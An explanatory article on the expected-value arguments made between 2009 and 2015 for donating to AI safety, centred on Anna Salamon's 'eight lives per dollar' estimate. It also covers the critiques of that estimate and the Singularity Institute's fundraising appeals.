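# Expected-value arguments for funding AI safety, from the 2009 Singularity Summit to early effective altruism

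## What is an expected-value argument for giving to AI safety?

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Between about 2009 and 2015, its supporters often argued for donating to it with a short calculation. They multiplied the probability that the work would avert a catastrophe by the number of lives that would otherwise be lost, then divided by the money spent. The best-known result, eight lives saved per dollar, comes from an October 2009 talk in New York by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit. She used a probability of 7 percent and the world population at the time. Other versions used far smaller probabilities but counted the enormous number of people who might live in the future, so an objection to one kind of calculation may not apply to the other.

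### Expected value

The calculation applies a standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to pick the act with the highest expected value. To find an act's expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and the walker gets soaked, and 10 if it stays dry and the walker has nothing to carry. The expected value of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it.

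Anyone who uses the rule has to say how much better one outcome is than another, not just rank them. If the soaking scores 2, walking with the umbrella 4 and a dry walk without it 8, the order of preference is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now comes out ahead, at 4.4 against 4. Counting lives is a convenient way to set the scores, since saving ten people then counts for exactly ten times as much as saving one. This is also a moral assumption, and not everyone in the later disputes accepted it.

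Decision theorists often treat a probability as a degree of belief, although the expected-value rule works equally well with objective chances. Forecasters can estimate the chance of rain from long records, but there are no records of catastrophes caused by advanced AI. The probabilities in these arguments are therefore degrees of belief, and two careful people can hold very different ones.

### From a project to a dollar

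With a catastrophe, the sum over outcomes shrinks to something simple. Call the probability of catastrophe without the work $p_0$, the probability with it $p_1$, and the number of lives at stake $N$. The work lowers the expected number of deaths from $p_0 N$ to $p_1 N$. Dividing the difference by the cost $C$ gives the form that nearly all of these arguments share:

$$\text{lives per dollar} = \frac{(p_0 - p_1) \times N}{C}$$

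Suppose a project costs $50 million and has a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. Dividing 0.05 by 50 million gives a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe per dollar. With about 7 billion people alive, that is about seven expected lives saved per dollar.

The project has a one-in-twenty chance of success, but each dollar changes the probability by only one in a billion because the project costs $50 million. Even a project certain to succeed at that price would change the probability by only one in fifty million per dollar.

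This calculation spreads the effect evenly across all the dollars given, which may seem odd because no single dollar does much. Charity evaluators had already faced this problem in global health. GiveWell, a group that researches charities for donors, conceded in its 2009 blog post *You can save a life* that a $1,000 gift would very likely not change what the Stop TB Partnership, a tuberculosis charity, did. But 50 to 100 such gifts could lead to a significantly larger grant and more people in treatment.

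The same reasoning applies to the invented project. Suppose extra money there has an effect only in steps of $50,000, and each completed step changes the probability of catastrophe by one in 20,000. A donor who gives $1,000 without knowing how close the next step is has a one in fifty chance of completing it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an expected change of one in a million, the same as if each dollar changed the probability by one in a billion.

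So the average is a fair guide to what one more gift does, provided the steps are all worth about the same. If the first few million dollars paid for most of the useful work, or the organisation already has more money than it can use, the marginal effect (what one additional dollar changes) is below the average.

The formula also does not guarantee that the difference $p_0 - p_1$ is positive. In August 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, a reader named Ian Turner asked what would follow if a charity trying to reduce the risk ended up causing the end of life. Another reader, Paul Crowley, replied that a donor need not be confident that the charity will succeed, only that it will reduce the risk on average by a non-negligible amount. This is right as a statement about expected value, but it leaves open how anyone would know even whether the charity lowers the risk or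 raises it. A third commenter accepted Crowley's point but still thought that donors should be especially vigilant in checking this.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

The 5 percent in the invented project is the product of two probabilities. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent without the project, and the project has a one in four chance of stopping a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives the difference-making probability, which is the 5 percent chance that safety work averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that one donation averts it is smaller still, at one in a billion for $1 and one in a million for $1,000.

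| Quantity | Value in the invented project |
|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without the project | 20 percent |
| Probability that the project averts it | 5 percent |
| Probability that a $1,000 donation averts it | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability that a $1 donation averts it | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Each of these probabilities can be misunderstood. A high probability of catastrophe is no reason to give if nobody can do anything about it, so arguing that AI is dangerous is not enough to justify a donation. The difference-making probability leaves out every case in which AI would have turned out safe anyway, so it can be small even when the researchers are very good. A sceptic who hears "one in a billion" may dismiss the whole enterprise as a fantasy without realising that the figure is the probability for a single dollar.

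People did talk past each other in this way. In the same comment thread, Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later wrote his doctoral thesis on shaping the far future, compared giving with voting. A vote in some swing states has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet few people think voting is absurd. Cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people who already exist. A one in 10 million chance of achieving that cut is equivalent to reducing the risk by one in a billion, and Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do as much.

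The reply to Beckstead used a different quantity, the probability that the Singularity Institute would succeed, and allowed that someone confident that this probability was above 0.01 percent would reach different conclusions. Beckstead was talking about one person's giving and the reply about a whole organisation, so we can't use either number to refute the other without knowing what share of the organisation's work the donor pays for.

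The same probability can also make giving look like a very good or a rather poor use of money, depending on the size of the donation it is attached to. In the invented project, one in a billion is the effect of a single dollar. Beckstead attached that figure to a lifetime of donations, which by his way of counting would save about seven lives in expectation. If those donations came to $100,000, the cost would be about $14,000 per life, much more than the best health charities then appeared to need. He chose the figure as a threshold above which the gift would no longer count as a "Pascal's mugging", a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to compel an absurd action, and not as a best estimate.

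### Who made the argument, and who heard it

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its original official purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. The Institute used "Friendly AI" to mean advanced AI designed to be safe and beneficial to humans. From 2010, its stated mission also included an aim to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances", which nearly matches the top line of the formula.

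The Institute ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Singularity University, a separate organisation, then acquired the conference. To avoid confusion between the two names, the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as MIRI (2013) announced that January.

The 2009 Summit took place in New York on 3 and 4 October. According to the programme and press reviews in Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*, over 800 people came to hear speakers including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the economist Robin Hanson and the investor Peter Thiel. Most of the talks had nothing to do with charity. Salamon spoke near the start on shaping an "intelligence explosion" and closed the programme with "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation".

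LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, was eight months old at the time. Yudkowsky had started it in February 2009 from his posts on Overcoming Bias, a group blog written mainly by him and Hanson. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces the project to his frustration with AI safety research and his wish to find and train more researchers by teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. The Institute described the site as a key venue for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first found the organisation there.

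GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, worked in finance when they and some colleagues looked for good charities and found little usable data. In 2007 the two left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and, by GiveWell's own account, turned the search into a full-time project. GiveWell looked mainly at health and poverty.

In Oxford, Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with 23 founding members, who had each pledged 10 percent of their income (Giving What We Can, 2019). EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* reports that within a year it had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million between them. These groups and their readers became the core of effective altruism, a movement that had no settled name until 2011 and that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

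The circles overlapped well before then. By mid-2010 Karnofsky was reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, had spoken with Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, and planned to attend that year's Summit. He wrote that the people around the Institute shared much of GiveWell's outlook, because they too thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible, but that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Effective altruists first surveyed their movement in 2014, and 255 of the 813 respondents said they had heard of it through LessWrong, more than through any other route.

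### Why a figure in lives per dollar was persuasive

By 2009 many of these donors were used to comparing charities by their cost per life saved. GiveWell considered $820 a reasonable estimate for mosquito nets from Population Services International, within a range of $623 to $2,367, and the philosopher Peter Singer repeated the figures in his book *The Life You Can Save*. One donor explained on GiveWell's blog how cost-effectiveness factored into choosing between two charities. The figures were about $545 per infant death averted for VillageReach, which improves the logistics of child vaccination, and roughly $150 to $750 for Stop TB. The donor wrote that the choice deserved "every bit as much effort as buying a $10,000 item".

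Giving What We Can also measured donations in lives saved, and its website had a calculator that estimated the number for a given pledge. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the estimate for Ord's own pledge was as many as 2,100 lives.

GiveWell had also explained to its readers that the life a donor saves is an "expected" life, in the sense of probability theory. Nobody will ever be able to identify the person, and the gift may well be wasted. Someone who had accepted this reasoning about tuberculosis had already accepted the step in the AI argument that newcomers tend to find strangest, and only the inputs were new. Once both causes are measured in the same unit, they can be compared directly. The AI estimate of seven lives per dollar is about 14 cents a life, and VillageReach's cost per life is nearly four thousand times as high.

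The same donors had reason to distrust such estimates, though. Singer's book described how the estimated cost of saving a life with mosquito nets rose as people checked it. The charity Nothing But Nets claimed that each $10 net saved a life. The economist Jeffrey Sachs allowed for children who would have survived without a net, and his estimates implied a cost of $200. That figure still didn't account for delivered nets that go unused. The philosopher Leif Wenar thought GiveWell's estimate of $820 was also inadequate, partly because another aid agency might have supplied the same nets anyway. In 2011 GiveWell found errors that had made an estimate in a standard reference work on global health wrong by a factor of about 100. Afterwards, it gave such calculations less weight than a charity's track record.

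People found those errors because they could count nets, doses and deaths. A donor to an organisation trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened had no such count to check. GiveWell's standing advice was that claims to save a life for a few cents are generally too optimistic.

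## How did a 2009 talk arrive at eight lives saved per dollar?

Salamon reached her figure of eight lives per dollar, or about 12 cents a life, a little over twelve minutes into a short talk. She mainly wanted people to estimate the value of what they might do before they did it, and she used work on AI safety as her example. The schedule that Kittross (2009) posted a few days before the Summit gave her the last slot, from 4:40 to 5:00 p.m., and described her subject as the safety and ethics of AI, but her actual title, "How much it matters to know what matters", described the talk better.

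### Estimating before acting

Salamon began by discussing how badly people make choices. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society that blogged the Summit live, reported her complaint that people act from roles rather than goals. She said they spend four years in medical school because the role of doctor seems important to them, but never do basic research on how salaries compare. The blogger found this a "strangely long wind-up". J. Storrs Hall, who reviewed the talks in Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, liked it much better. He took her question to be how much time you should spend thinking about what to think about. In the 1990s, he had worked on a version of that question about how an AI system should divide up its computing resources.

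Decision theorists call the quantity behind this question the value of information. Suppose a donor has $1,000 and must choose between two charities. One will certainly save one life. The other has even odds of saving four lives or none, depending on whether its method works. Without research, the donor should pick the risky charity, which saves two lives in expectation. If a day's research would reveal whether the method works, the donor could pick the risky charity if it does, saving four lives, and the safe one if it doesn't, saving one. That averages 2.5 lives, half a life more than without research, so the day's research is worth half a life. For a donor with $1 million, it is worth 500 lives, provided both charities can use the extra money equally well.

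About seven minutes into the talk, Salamon drew two principles from this. People should write down their estimates, even inaccurate ones, and they should not trust them too much ("estimates in, estimates out"). People can use a rough estimate to see where a more careful one would be worth the effort. She told the audience to recalculate more carefully if an issue might be high stakes.

### Four guesses and their product

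She then applied the method to AI, with a slide that multiplied four probabilities.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody eventually builds AI | 80 percent |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80 percent |
| We manage to create safeguards | 40 percent |
| Current work is the reason we manage | 30 percent |

The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the steps above it have already happened. The 30 percent is therefore the chance that current work led to the safeguards, given a future in which AI arrives, would have killed everyone, and is stopped by safeguards that work. It is not the overall chance that current work saves the world. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a LessWrong post that reused her numbers, also specified that the top row requires AI to arrive before humanity dies out in some other way. On that reading, the missing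 20 percent includes futures in which a war or a plague kills everyone first.

$$0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.0768$$

That is 7.7 percent, which the slide gave as 7 percent.

None of the four numbers came from data, though Salamon's opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, gave reasons to think that AI without safeguards would be deadly. She argued that a powerful enough intelligence will rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most ways of rearranging people, or the environment they live in, would kill them. Some suggested that an AI would keep humans as trading partners, but she said it could probably design better ones. Others hoped that it would ignore us, as we ignore ants. She replied that people have left less and less alone as they have found uses for more of the world.

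She also thought people could design a safe AI, much as a bridge builder can make one reliable bridge without understanding every possible bridge, though she called it difficult. Her arguments support a high estimate for the danger and a middling one for the safeguards, but they don't explain why the danger should be 80 percent rather than 50 or 95.

She used 7 billion for the number of lives at stake, slightly more than the world population at the time. She meant this as a lower bound, noting that it left out all future generations. Seven percent of 7 billion is 490 million expected lives.

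### From half a billion lives to $100

Salamon divided her estimate of lives saved by the effort required, measured in time and in money. A reader quoted her from the recording in the comments on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). She put the result at "something like 800 lives" for each half day of time and, "per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives". The reader added that the slide on screen at that moment made the same point, so the estimate was a planned part of the talk. Dividing 800 by 100 gives the eight lives per dollar that people remembered.

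These results imply the size of the whole effort. A half day of work and $100 each save 800 lives, so saving 490 million lives would take about 610,000 half days, or 610,000 payments of $100. That is roughly 1,200 person-years at 250 working days a year, or roughly $60 million, which works out to $50,000 per person-year. These totals are calculated from her results, not quoted from the talk. Using 7.7 percent instead of the rounded 7 would make them about a tenth larger.

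The $50,000 is realistic for the people concerned. GiveWell's (2011) notes from a conversation with the Institute list salaries of about $50,000 for its chief operating officer, $60,000 for Vassar, $80,000 for Yudkowsky and $36,000 for Salamon.

The $60 million is harder to reconcile with the Institute's budget. A commenter on the same fundraising appeal, who had not watched the talk, calculated that eight lives per dollar implied about a one in a billion chance of averting extinction per dollar, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance from doubling the organisation's budget for a year. Those figures imply a budget of around $500,000, and at that rate the Institute would have taken 120 years to spend $60 million. So the effort Salamon put at $60 million was presumably much bigger than one small nonprofit's current spending, perhaps the work of a whole field or many years of future work. Eight lives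 per dollar is then an average over that effort, and a gift to the Institute in 2009 could have been worth more or less than the average.

Salamon's figure for the value of time bears on the talk's main subject, the value of thinking before acting. A researcher's year has about 500 half days, worth 400,000 lives at her rate. Using one of them to check the plan for the year takes time worth 800 lives, so the check is worthwhile if it makes the rest of the year about 0.2 percent more valuable. That threshold would be the same if a half day were worth eight lives or a hundredth of a life, so her advice to think before acting was sound whether or not she was right about AI.

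### What the 7 percent measures

The live blogger at The New Atlantis reported that Salamon had put the risk from AI at 7 percent and guessed that she meant "a 7 percent chance of the world ending". Multiplying out every branch on her slide gives a much higher chance, but the mistake was easy to make because, as the blogger wrote, she "breezes through" the calculations.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
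|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI | 0.2 | 20.0 percent |
| AI arrives and is harmless even without safeguards | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16.0 percent |
| AI arrives, safeguards fail, everyone dies | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 38.4 percent |
| Safeguards succeed and would have done so without current work | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 17.9 percent |
| Safeguards succeed because of current work | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 7.7 percent |

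If the four numbers are right, AI has about a 38 percent chance of killing everyone, even with the current work going on. Without that work, the outcome in the bottom row would also be everyone's death, which would bring the total to about 46 percent. The gap between the two totals is the 7 percent difference-making probability. It is large enough that Yudkowsky later cited it when he denied that the talk was a case of Pascal's wager.

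The blogger's reading would have made the calculation useless to a donor, because it leaves out how much of the risk a donation could remove. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* came closer, treating 7 percent as the chance that the Institute's work at the time would save the world. That is the right kind of probability, but the paper replaces Salamon's "current work" with the Institute's work, and people were still arguing about that substitution years later.

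### "The bargain seems robust"

Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures. But she also said she had discussed it with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". She thought the estimate might be about ten times lower in a "soft takeoff", where AI improves gradually, but that even then a little money or time would do an unprecedented amount of good.

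The arithmetic supports this claim. A result ten times lower would be 0.8 lives per dollar, or $1.25 per life, and VillageReach's $545 would still be more than 400 times as expensive. Halving all four probabilities would divide the result by 16 and raise the cost to about $2 per life. For the cost to reach $545, the true probabilities would have to be roughly 10, 10, 5 and 4 percent, each about an eighth of Salamon's estimate. Someone could therefore think all four estimates were far too optimistic and still conclude that AI safety was the cheaper way to save a life.

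But this kind of robustness only covers errors spread over the four factors, and a single factor can be wrong by any amount. If researchers in 2009 were studying a kind of AI that nobody would ever build, the right number for the last row might be close to zero, however good the other three estimates were. Talking to many people is also a weak check when they all start from the same chain of steps.

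One LessWrong commenter later called the method itself a travesty of a Fermi estimate. In a Fermi estimate, you break an unknown quantity into factors that you can guess separately. For example, you might estimate the number of piano tuners in a city from its population and the share of homes with a piano. This tends to work because you know something about each factor and the errors partly cancel. The commenter complained that Salamon had pulled her factors out of thin air and arrived at a result that suited her. That is harsh, given her warnings, but she had no record of past cases to check any of the four factors against.

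In *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, another person redoes Salamon's calculation by dividing the future into possible worlds. The post gives a 20 percent chance to a world where intelligence is conceptually clean and someone can prove a design safe, and a 60 percent chance to one where intelligence is messy and depends heavily on context. For the clean world, the post keeps all of Salamon's numbers because its author had no strong arguments against them, and gets 20 percent of 7 percent, or 1.4 percent. For the messy world, it uses 70, 80, 30 and 20 percent, which multiply to about 3 percent, and 60 percent of that is 1.8 percent.

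Changing the probabilities has so far cut the answer only by about half. Which research the money would pay for makes much more difference. The 1.8 percent figure assumes an institute working on how to make messy AI safe, but none existed, and the Singularity Institute worked on clean AI. According to the post, discouraging work on messy AI would raise the danger if the world turned out to be messy, so in that case a donation to the Institute might have a small negative effect on expected lives.

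Readers of the post criticized the numbers. One wrote that a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" was "entirely devoid of content", and another pointed out that the 80 percent was Salamon's. Someone else built a calculator with her values as the defaults and reported that almost any research on existential risk gave huge returns. That could mean all such research is cost-effective, but it could equally mean that multiplying by 7 billion lives makes anything look cost-effective.

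### What the slide left out

In every branch of Salamon's calculation, current work either saves the world or makes no difference. In *All heil the Robot Jesus*, a blog post that is mostly abuse, Dmytry (2012) rightly points out that someone who works out a single favourable consequence has computed only one term of an expected value, not an estimate of the total.

In his example, each flap of a pet butterfly's wings has a 1 percent chance of setting off hurricanes that kill 800 people. Keeping the butterfly still could also set off hurricanes, so it is a mistake to conclude that preventing a flap saves eight lives on average. For AI, he imagined an otherwise safe design in which a typing error reverses the sign of the goal, so that the machine maximises suffering. He meant this to show how easily a story can reverse an expected-value estimate, not as a prediction, and he told readers to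 ignore his calculation along with the eight lives per dollar.

The butterfly is an imperfect analogy for safety research. Nobody knows whether a given flap starts a hurricane or prevents one, so the two possibilities cancel, but people trying to make AI safe have at least some reason to expect that they will help more often than they harm. The chance of harm still matters, and it can be added to the calculation on Salamon's slide. If current work had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the net effect would fall from 7.7 percent to 5.7 percent, and the result from eight lives per dollar to about six. If that chance were above 7.7 percent, the work would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented. Salamon gave no figure for it, which amounts to assuming it is zero.

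Hall objected to the other half of the calculation, the value of the outcomes. Salamon had counted only humans and left out what Hall called the utility "of, and to, the possible future AIs themselves". He argued that people value humans above animals and animals above plants because they value intelligence, consciousness and the qualities that go with them. In his view, future AIs would have those qualities at least as much as we do, and leaving the AIs out would be "egocentric selfishness".

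He didn't say how large the correction should be or which way it should go. If the AIs that replaced us had good lives, the catastrophe on Salamon's slide would be less of a loss than she assumed. But a future with safe AI might also be full of AIs leading good lives, in which case she had undervalued success. Either way, her lower bound is hard to refute, because 7 billion people would still die in the catastrophe whatever replaced them. The objection matters much more to someone who also counts the people who might live later, since AIs could live in that future instead.

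Salamon's opening talk had given a partial answer. She said that humans care about things like curiosity, play and love because of how they happened to evolve, and that an AI with a different origin would be no more likely to share those values than aliens would be to share our language. A reader asked a similar question under *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*: why did the survival of humanity matter more than the survival of intelligent life in any form? The reply was that people should want minds with humane values to survive, a group broader than humanity but much narrower than all possible intelligences. Salamon did not share Hall's assumption that intelligence brings most of what we value with it.

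Apart from this quibble, Hall thought her conclusion "absolutely correct", which he took to be that the world should spend much more effort on AI and nanotechnology. He suggested that the Institute's speakers had accidentally made one of the best cases for developing AI as fast as possible, by showing how badly humans make decisions. The live blogger also heard a closing appeal to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. Neither mentioned the difference between making AI safe and making it sooner, although three of the four numbers on the slide depended on safeguards.

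### The dispute over whose dollar it was

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the Institute (by then renamed MIRI), listed some of its numbers on his blog. One entry, attributed to Salamon, read "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The line then appeared in a LessWrong discussion of overconfident claims in effective altruism, alongside GiveWell's 2009 estimate that VillageReach would save lives for under $1,000 each.

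A defender of MIRI accused Kruel of misrepresenting the estimate, saying that it had not been about funding MIRI, that Salamon had hedged it heavily except for the remark about robustness, and that she had since retracted it.

The defender was right about the wording. Salamon had spoken of "$100 of funding" and named no recipient in that sentence, and the implied total of $60 million makes little sense as one small organisation's budget. But she was on the Institute's staff, and by the live blogger's account she ended by asking people to fund it. There was hardly anywhere else to send the money in 2009. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did less work on AI risk then than it did later, and Giving What We Can had not yet launched. A listener who wanted to save eight lives per dollar would naturally have donated to the Singularity Institute. Even someone inside the organisation, when asked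 about the figure before the Institute changed its name, could not remember whether Salamon had meant donations to the Institute or to work on existential risk in general.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, complained that Kruel had taken the number from the video without Salamon's warning against trusting it. But he also quoted her next remark, that the bargain was robust, and wrote that he "definitely" disagreed and didn't think the estimate was "anywhere near that robust". This was a substantial concession, because her claim of robustness conflicted with her warning. Without that claim, the number is a rough first estimate that Salamon had told people to redo.

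Another commenter asked whether the figure was MIRI's official position, since as far as he knew nobody had retracted it. The reply was that MIRI had no official positions on such questions, only the opinions of the individuals who worked there. Even if that was so, donors had been hearing the number for years by then, and people can easily mistake an individual's opinion for the organisation's when it is given in the last talk of the organisation's own conference.

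Salamon then joined the discussion and agreed with Muehlhauser. She wrote that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, that her estimate of the impact of donations on AI risk was "lower (though still high)", and that she would not say "that a particular calculation is robust". Kruel could hardly have included this in September, since she was responding to the argument his list had started. She had withdrawn her confidence in the calculation but kept most of the conclusion, so "retracted" is too strong a word. A reader asked her for a new figure, however rough, such as "more likely than not between $1 and $50 per life saved". Even $1 per life is eight times the cost she had given in New York.

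## What did the Singularity Institute and its supporters tell donors?

In four fundraising appeals issued between December 2009 and the end of 2011, the Institute told donors that their money could do an extraordinary amount of good, but gave no number of lives and no probability of success. Numbers such as eight lives per dollar, which Kruel's list made look like the Institute's sales pitch, came from talks and comment threads, where supporters, staff and sceptics argued about them in public.

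### The appeals

The Institute often raised money through matching campaigns, in which sponsors match other donations dollar for dollar, up to a limit. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported that one such campaign, for $400,000 with Thiel's backing, was to fund research on "safe, stable self-improving systems".

The next appeals came closer to an expected-value argument. Two months after Salamon's talk, MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009) offered donors "unusually good philanthropic returns", which it explained as better odds of a good outcome from advanced AI and lower odds of human extinction. This describes the difference $p_0 - p_1$ but gives no value for either term. A year later, MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) defined "optimal philanthropy" as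 maximising the expected future benefit to humanity per dollar. That definition covers the whole formula, but the Institute claimed only "an extraordinary chance to make a difference" for itself.

Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and one of the sponsors that winter, wrote in a testimonial that he expected machines to replace humans as the planet's dominant force this century. He thought it impossible to overestimate the importance of the Institute's work because people would have only one chance to get the transition right. He said he had found no organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously. These claims bear on how high the stakes are and how few people are working on the problem, but not on how likely the Institute was to succeed.

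In *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), the Institute quoted Thiel, who approached giving as an investor. He asked where a small amount of money could make a big difference, and called the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy", which is a claim about the marginal effect of a donation. He supported it by pointing to the staff's talent and how much they had done on a very small budget.

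The only numerical claim about impact in the same appeal was that matching let donors double theirs. This is true only if the sponsors would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something much less useful. If they would have given it to the Institute anyway, a donor's dollar adds only one dollar to the Institute's funds. One reader donated after complaining that the Institute was creating an artificial sense of urgency, since it had run a similar campaign before and would surely run another.

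At the end of 2011, some supporters thought the Institute was underselling itself. In a comment on Louie (2011), *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, one pointed out that the first item on the list of plans for the money was the Singularity Summit. The Summit generally broke even or made a little money, so an extra dollar would not decide whether it took place. This supporter wanted a page arguing at length that the Institute was the best use of anyone's charity dollars, and drafted one.

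Another reader had looked up GiveWell's interview with the Institute from earlier that year and thought it a bad sign that the Institute had no immediate plans for new money. Muehlhauser answered that Jasen Murray, who had spoken for the Institute, had not represented its positions well, and that it had since published a strategic plan. Louie, who had posted the appeal, said it was a lie to call the conversation an interview with the Institute, because Murray was only running a summer programme.

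Karnofsky then explained that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, and Vassar had arranged the interview with Murray. He said that Murray, Vassar and a colleague, Amy Willey, had all seen the notes before GiveWell published them, and that he had included their corrections. Louie thanked him and admitted not having known any of this. A donor asking what the money was for could thus get different answers from GiveWell's notes and the people raising it.

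### Eight lives per dollar in the comments

Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar reached donors through the comments on the summer 2011 appeal. A donor to the Institute cited Salamon's talk in reply to a sceptic who preferred to give to malaria nets. Peter Wildeford thought eight lives per dollar was "an awful, awful lot", but promised to look into the claim and to give his money to the Institute if it was true. Someone else said that a back-of-the-envelope calculation that produces a number like that is probably wrong.

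The commenter Steven Kaas (steven0461) converted the figure into a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world per dollar, or 1 in 2,000 for doubling the Institute's budget for a year. This is easier to judge than a number of lives because it doesn't depend on the size of the world population. At that rate, keeping the budget doubled for 20 years would have about a 1 percent chance of saving the world. Kaas didn't find this obviously crazy, but he wouldn't believe it of an organisation just because it claimed to be reducing the risk of extinction.

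Vassar replied that the figure was in line with his own estimates, which he said rested on more than the Institute's stated aims. He also didn't think any credible method could give an estimate ten or more times lower.

Vassar's reply matters for the later dispute over whether the figure was about funding the Institute. Kaas had applied the figure to the Institute's own budget, and Vassar, the Institute's president, agreed with him underneath one of its official appeals. Vassar was also more confident than Salamon, who had allowed for a figure ten times lower. He gave no calculation, so readers could not tell whether his estimates were independent of hers.

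### A hundred papers on AI safety

Other supporters did explain their calculations. In 2011 the Institute ran a one-week Rationality Minicamp, where some participants spent an evening estimating how much a dollar could reduce the risk from AI. One of them wrote up the result as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*.

In the model, one researcher, picked at random from everyone in the field, will have the key insight that makes advanced AI possible. Humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously and dies out otherwise. Persuading 30 percent of all researchers to take safety seriously would then lower the chance of extinction by 30 percentage points.

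The participants put the risk from AI at 10 percent. They guessed that 30 percent of researchers didn't take safety seriously at the time but would do so if they saw 100 good papers about it in the right journals. For the cost of each paper they used the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year, about $100,000. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{100 \times 100{,}000} = 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

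or three in a billion. Multiplying by 7 billion people gives 21 lives per dollar. The post puts it at "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten.

The slip affects the writer's next step. Suspicious of such a high number, the writer asked how wrong the model would have to be before AI safety stopped being an extraordinarily good deal, and concluded that it would have to be off by a factor of at least a thousand. At two lives per dollar, an error that size does bring the cost to about $500 per life, close to GiveWell's figure for VillageReach. At 21 lives per dollar, the model would have to be off by a factor of more than ten thousand. The writer couldn't find even a thousandfold error, and resolved to work on AI safety and, if ever very rich, to donate to the Institute.

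Yudkowsky objected that this contained a large error. A researcher who worries about safety doesn't necessarily know how to build a safe AI, he said, and that might need completely different methods from building an unsafe one. At most, persuasion could make the researcher quit, and then the next person in line would build the dangerous version. He compared this to dealing through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. He thought persuading academics would only delay the danger, and not for long. The lasting solution, in his view, was for a team to solve the harder problem of building a safe AI first, which he was trying to do.

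A defender of the model admitted that it overestimated the effect, though not by orders of magnitude. The defender added that much of the work needed to make AI safe was research that universities could do, if academics thought it worthwhile. Another reader similarly argued that universities employed far more clever people than the Institute ever would and already had a system for funding them. Papers that brought some of these people into the field would do more than delay a disaster.

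Another participant in the camp's discussions objected to picking the researcher at random. The commenter argued that companies and armies compete, and projects that skimp on safety can move faster, so the first to succeed is more likely than average to be reckless. The commenter thought similar assumptions would also exaggerate the chances of success for Yudkowsky's plan, in which a small team would build safe AI in a basement.

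Guy Srinivasan, one of the sponsors of that summer's matching campaign, put rough numbers on these doubts. He thought it 89 percent likely that other researchers would soon reach the key insight too, so that one careful researcher would gain the world only a few years. He estimated that this, together with the chance that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, cut the value of the papers by a factor of ten.

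Srinivasan also doubted that most of the people the papers persuaded would be careful enough. He guessed that caution had a 50 percent chance of working for 2 percent of them, a 10 percent chance for another 10 percent, and about a 1 percent chance for the rest. The average is roughly 3 percent, which cuts the estimate by a further factor of 30. His two reductions lower the correct figure of 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or about $14 per life.

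One commenter concluded that very smart people in a setting devoted to rationality had built and examined a simple model that could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so the commenter would be especially wary of basing decisions on such models. That's fair, but even after Srinivasan's reductions, AI safety still costs about a fortieth as much per life as VillageReach.

The model also divides the effect of 100 papers equally among them, which may understate or overstate the effect of the early ones. A reader wondered what the eleventh paper could say about the dangers of AI that the first ten hadn't. If ten papers are enough to persuade most of the people who can be persuaded, the first dollars do far more than the average. But researchers may ignore the subject until there are enough papers to make it respectable, in which case a single paper achieves very little unless somebody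 pays for the rest.

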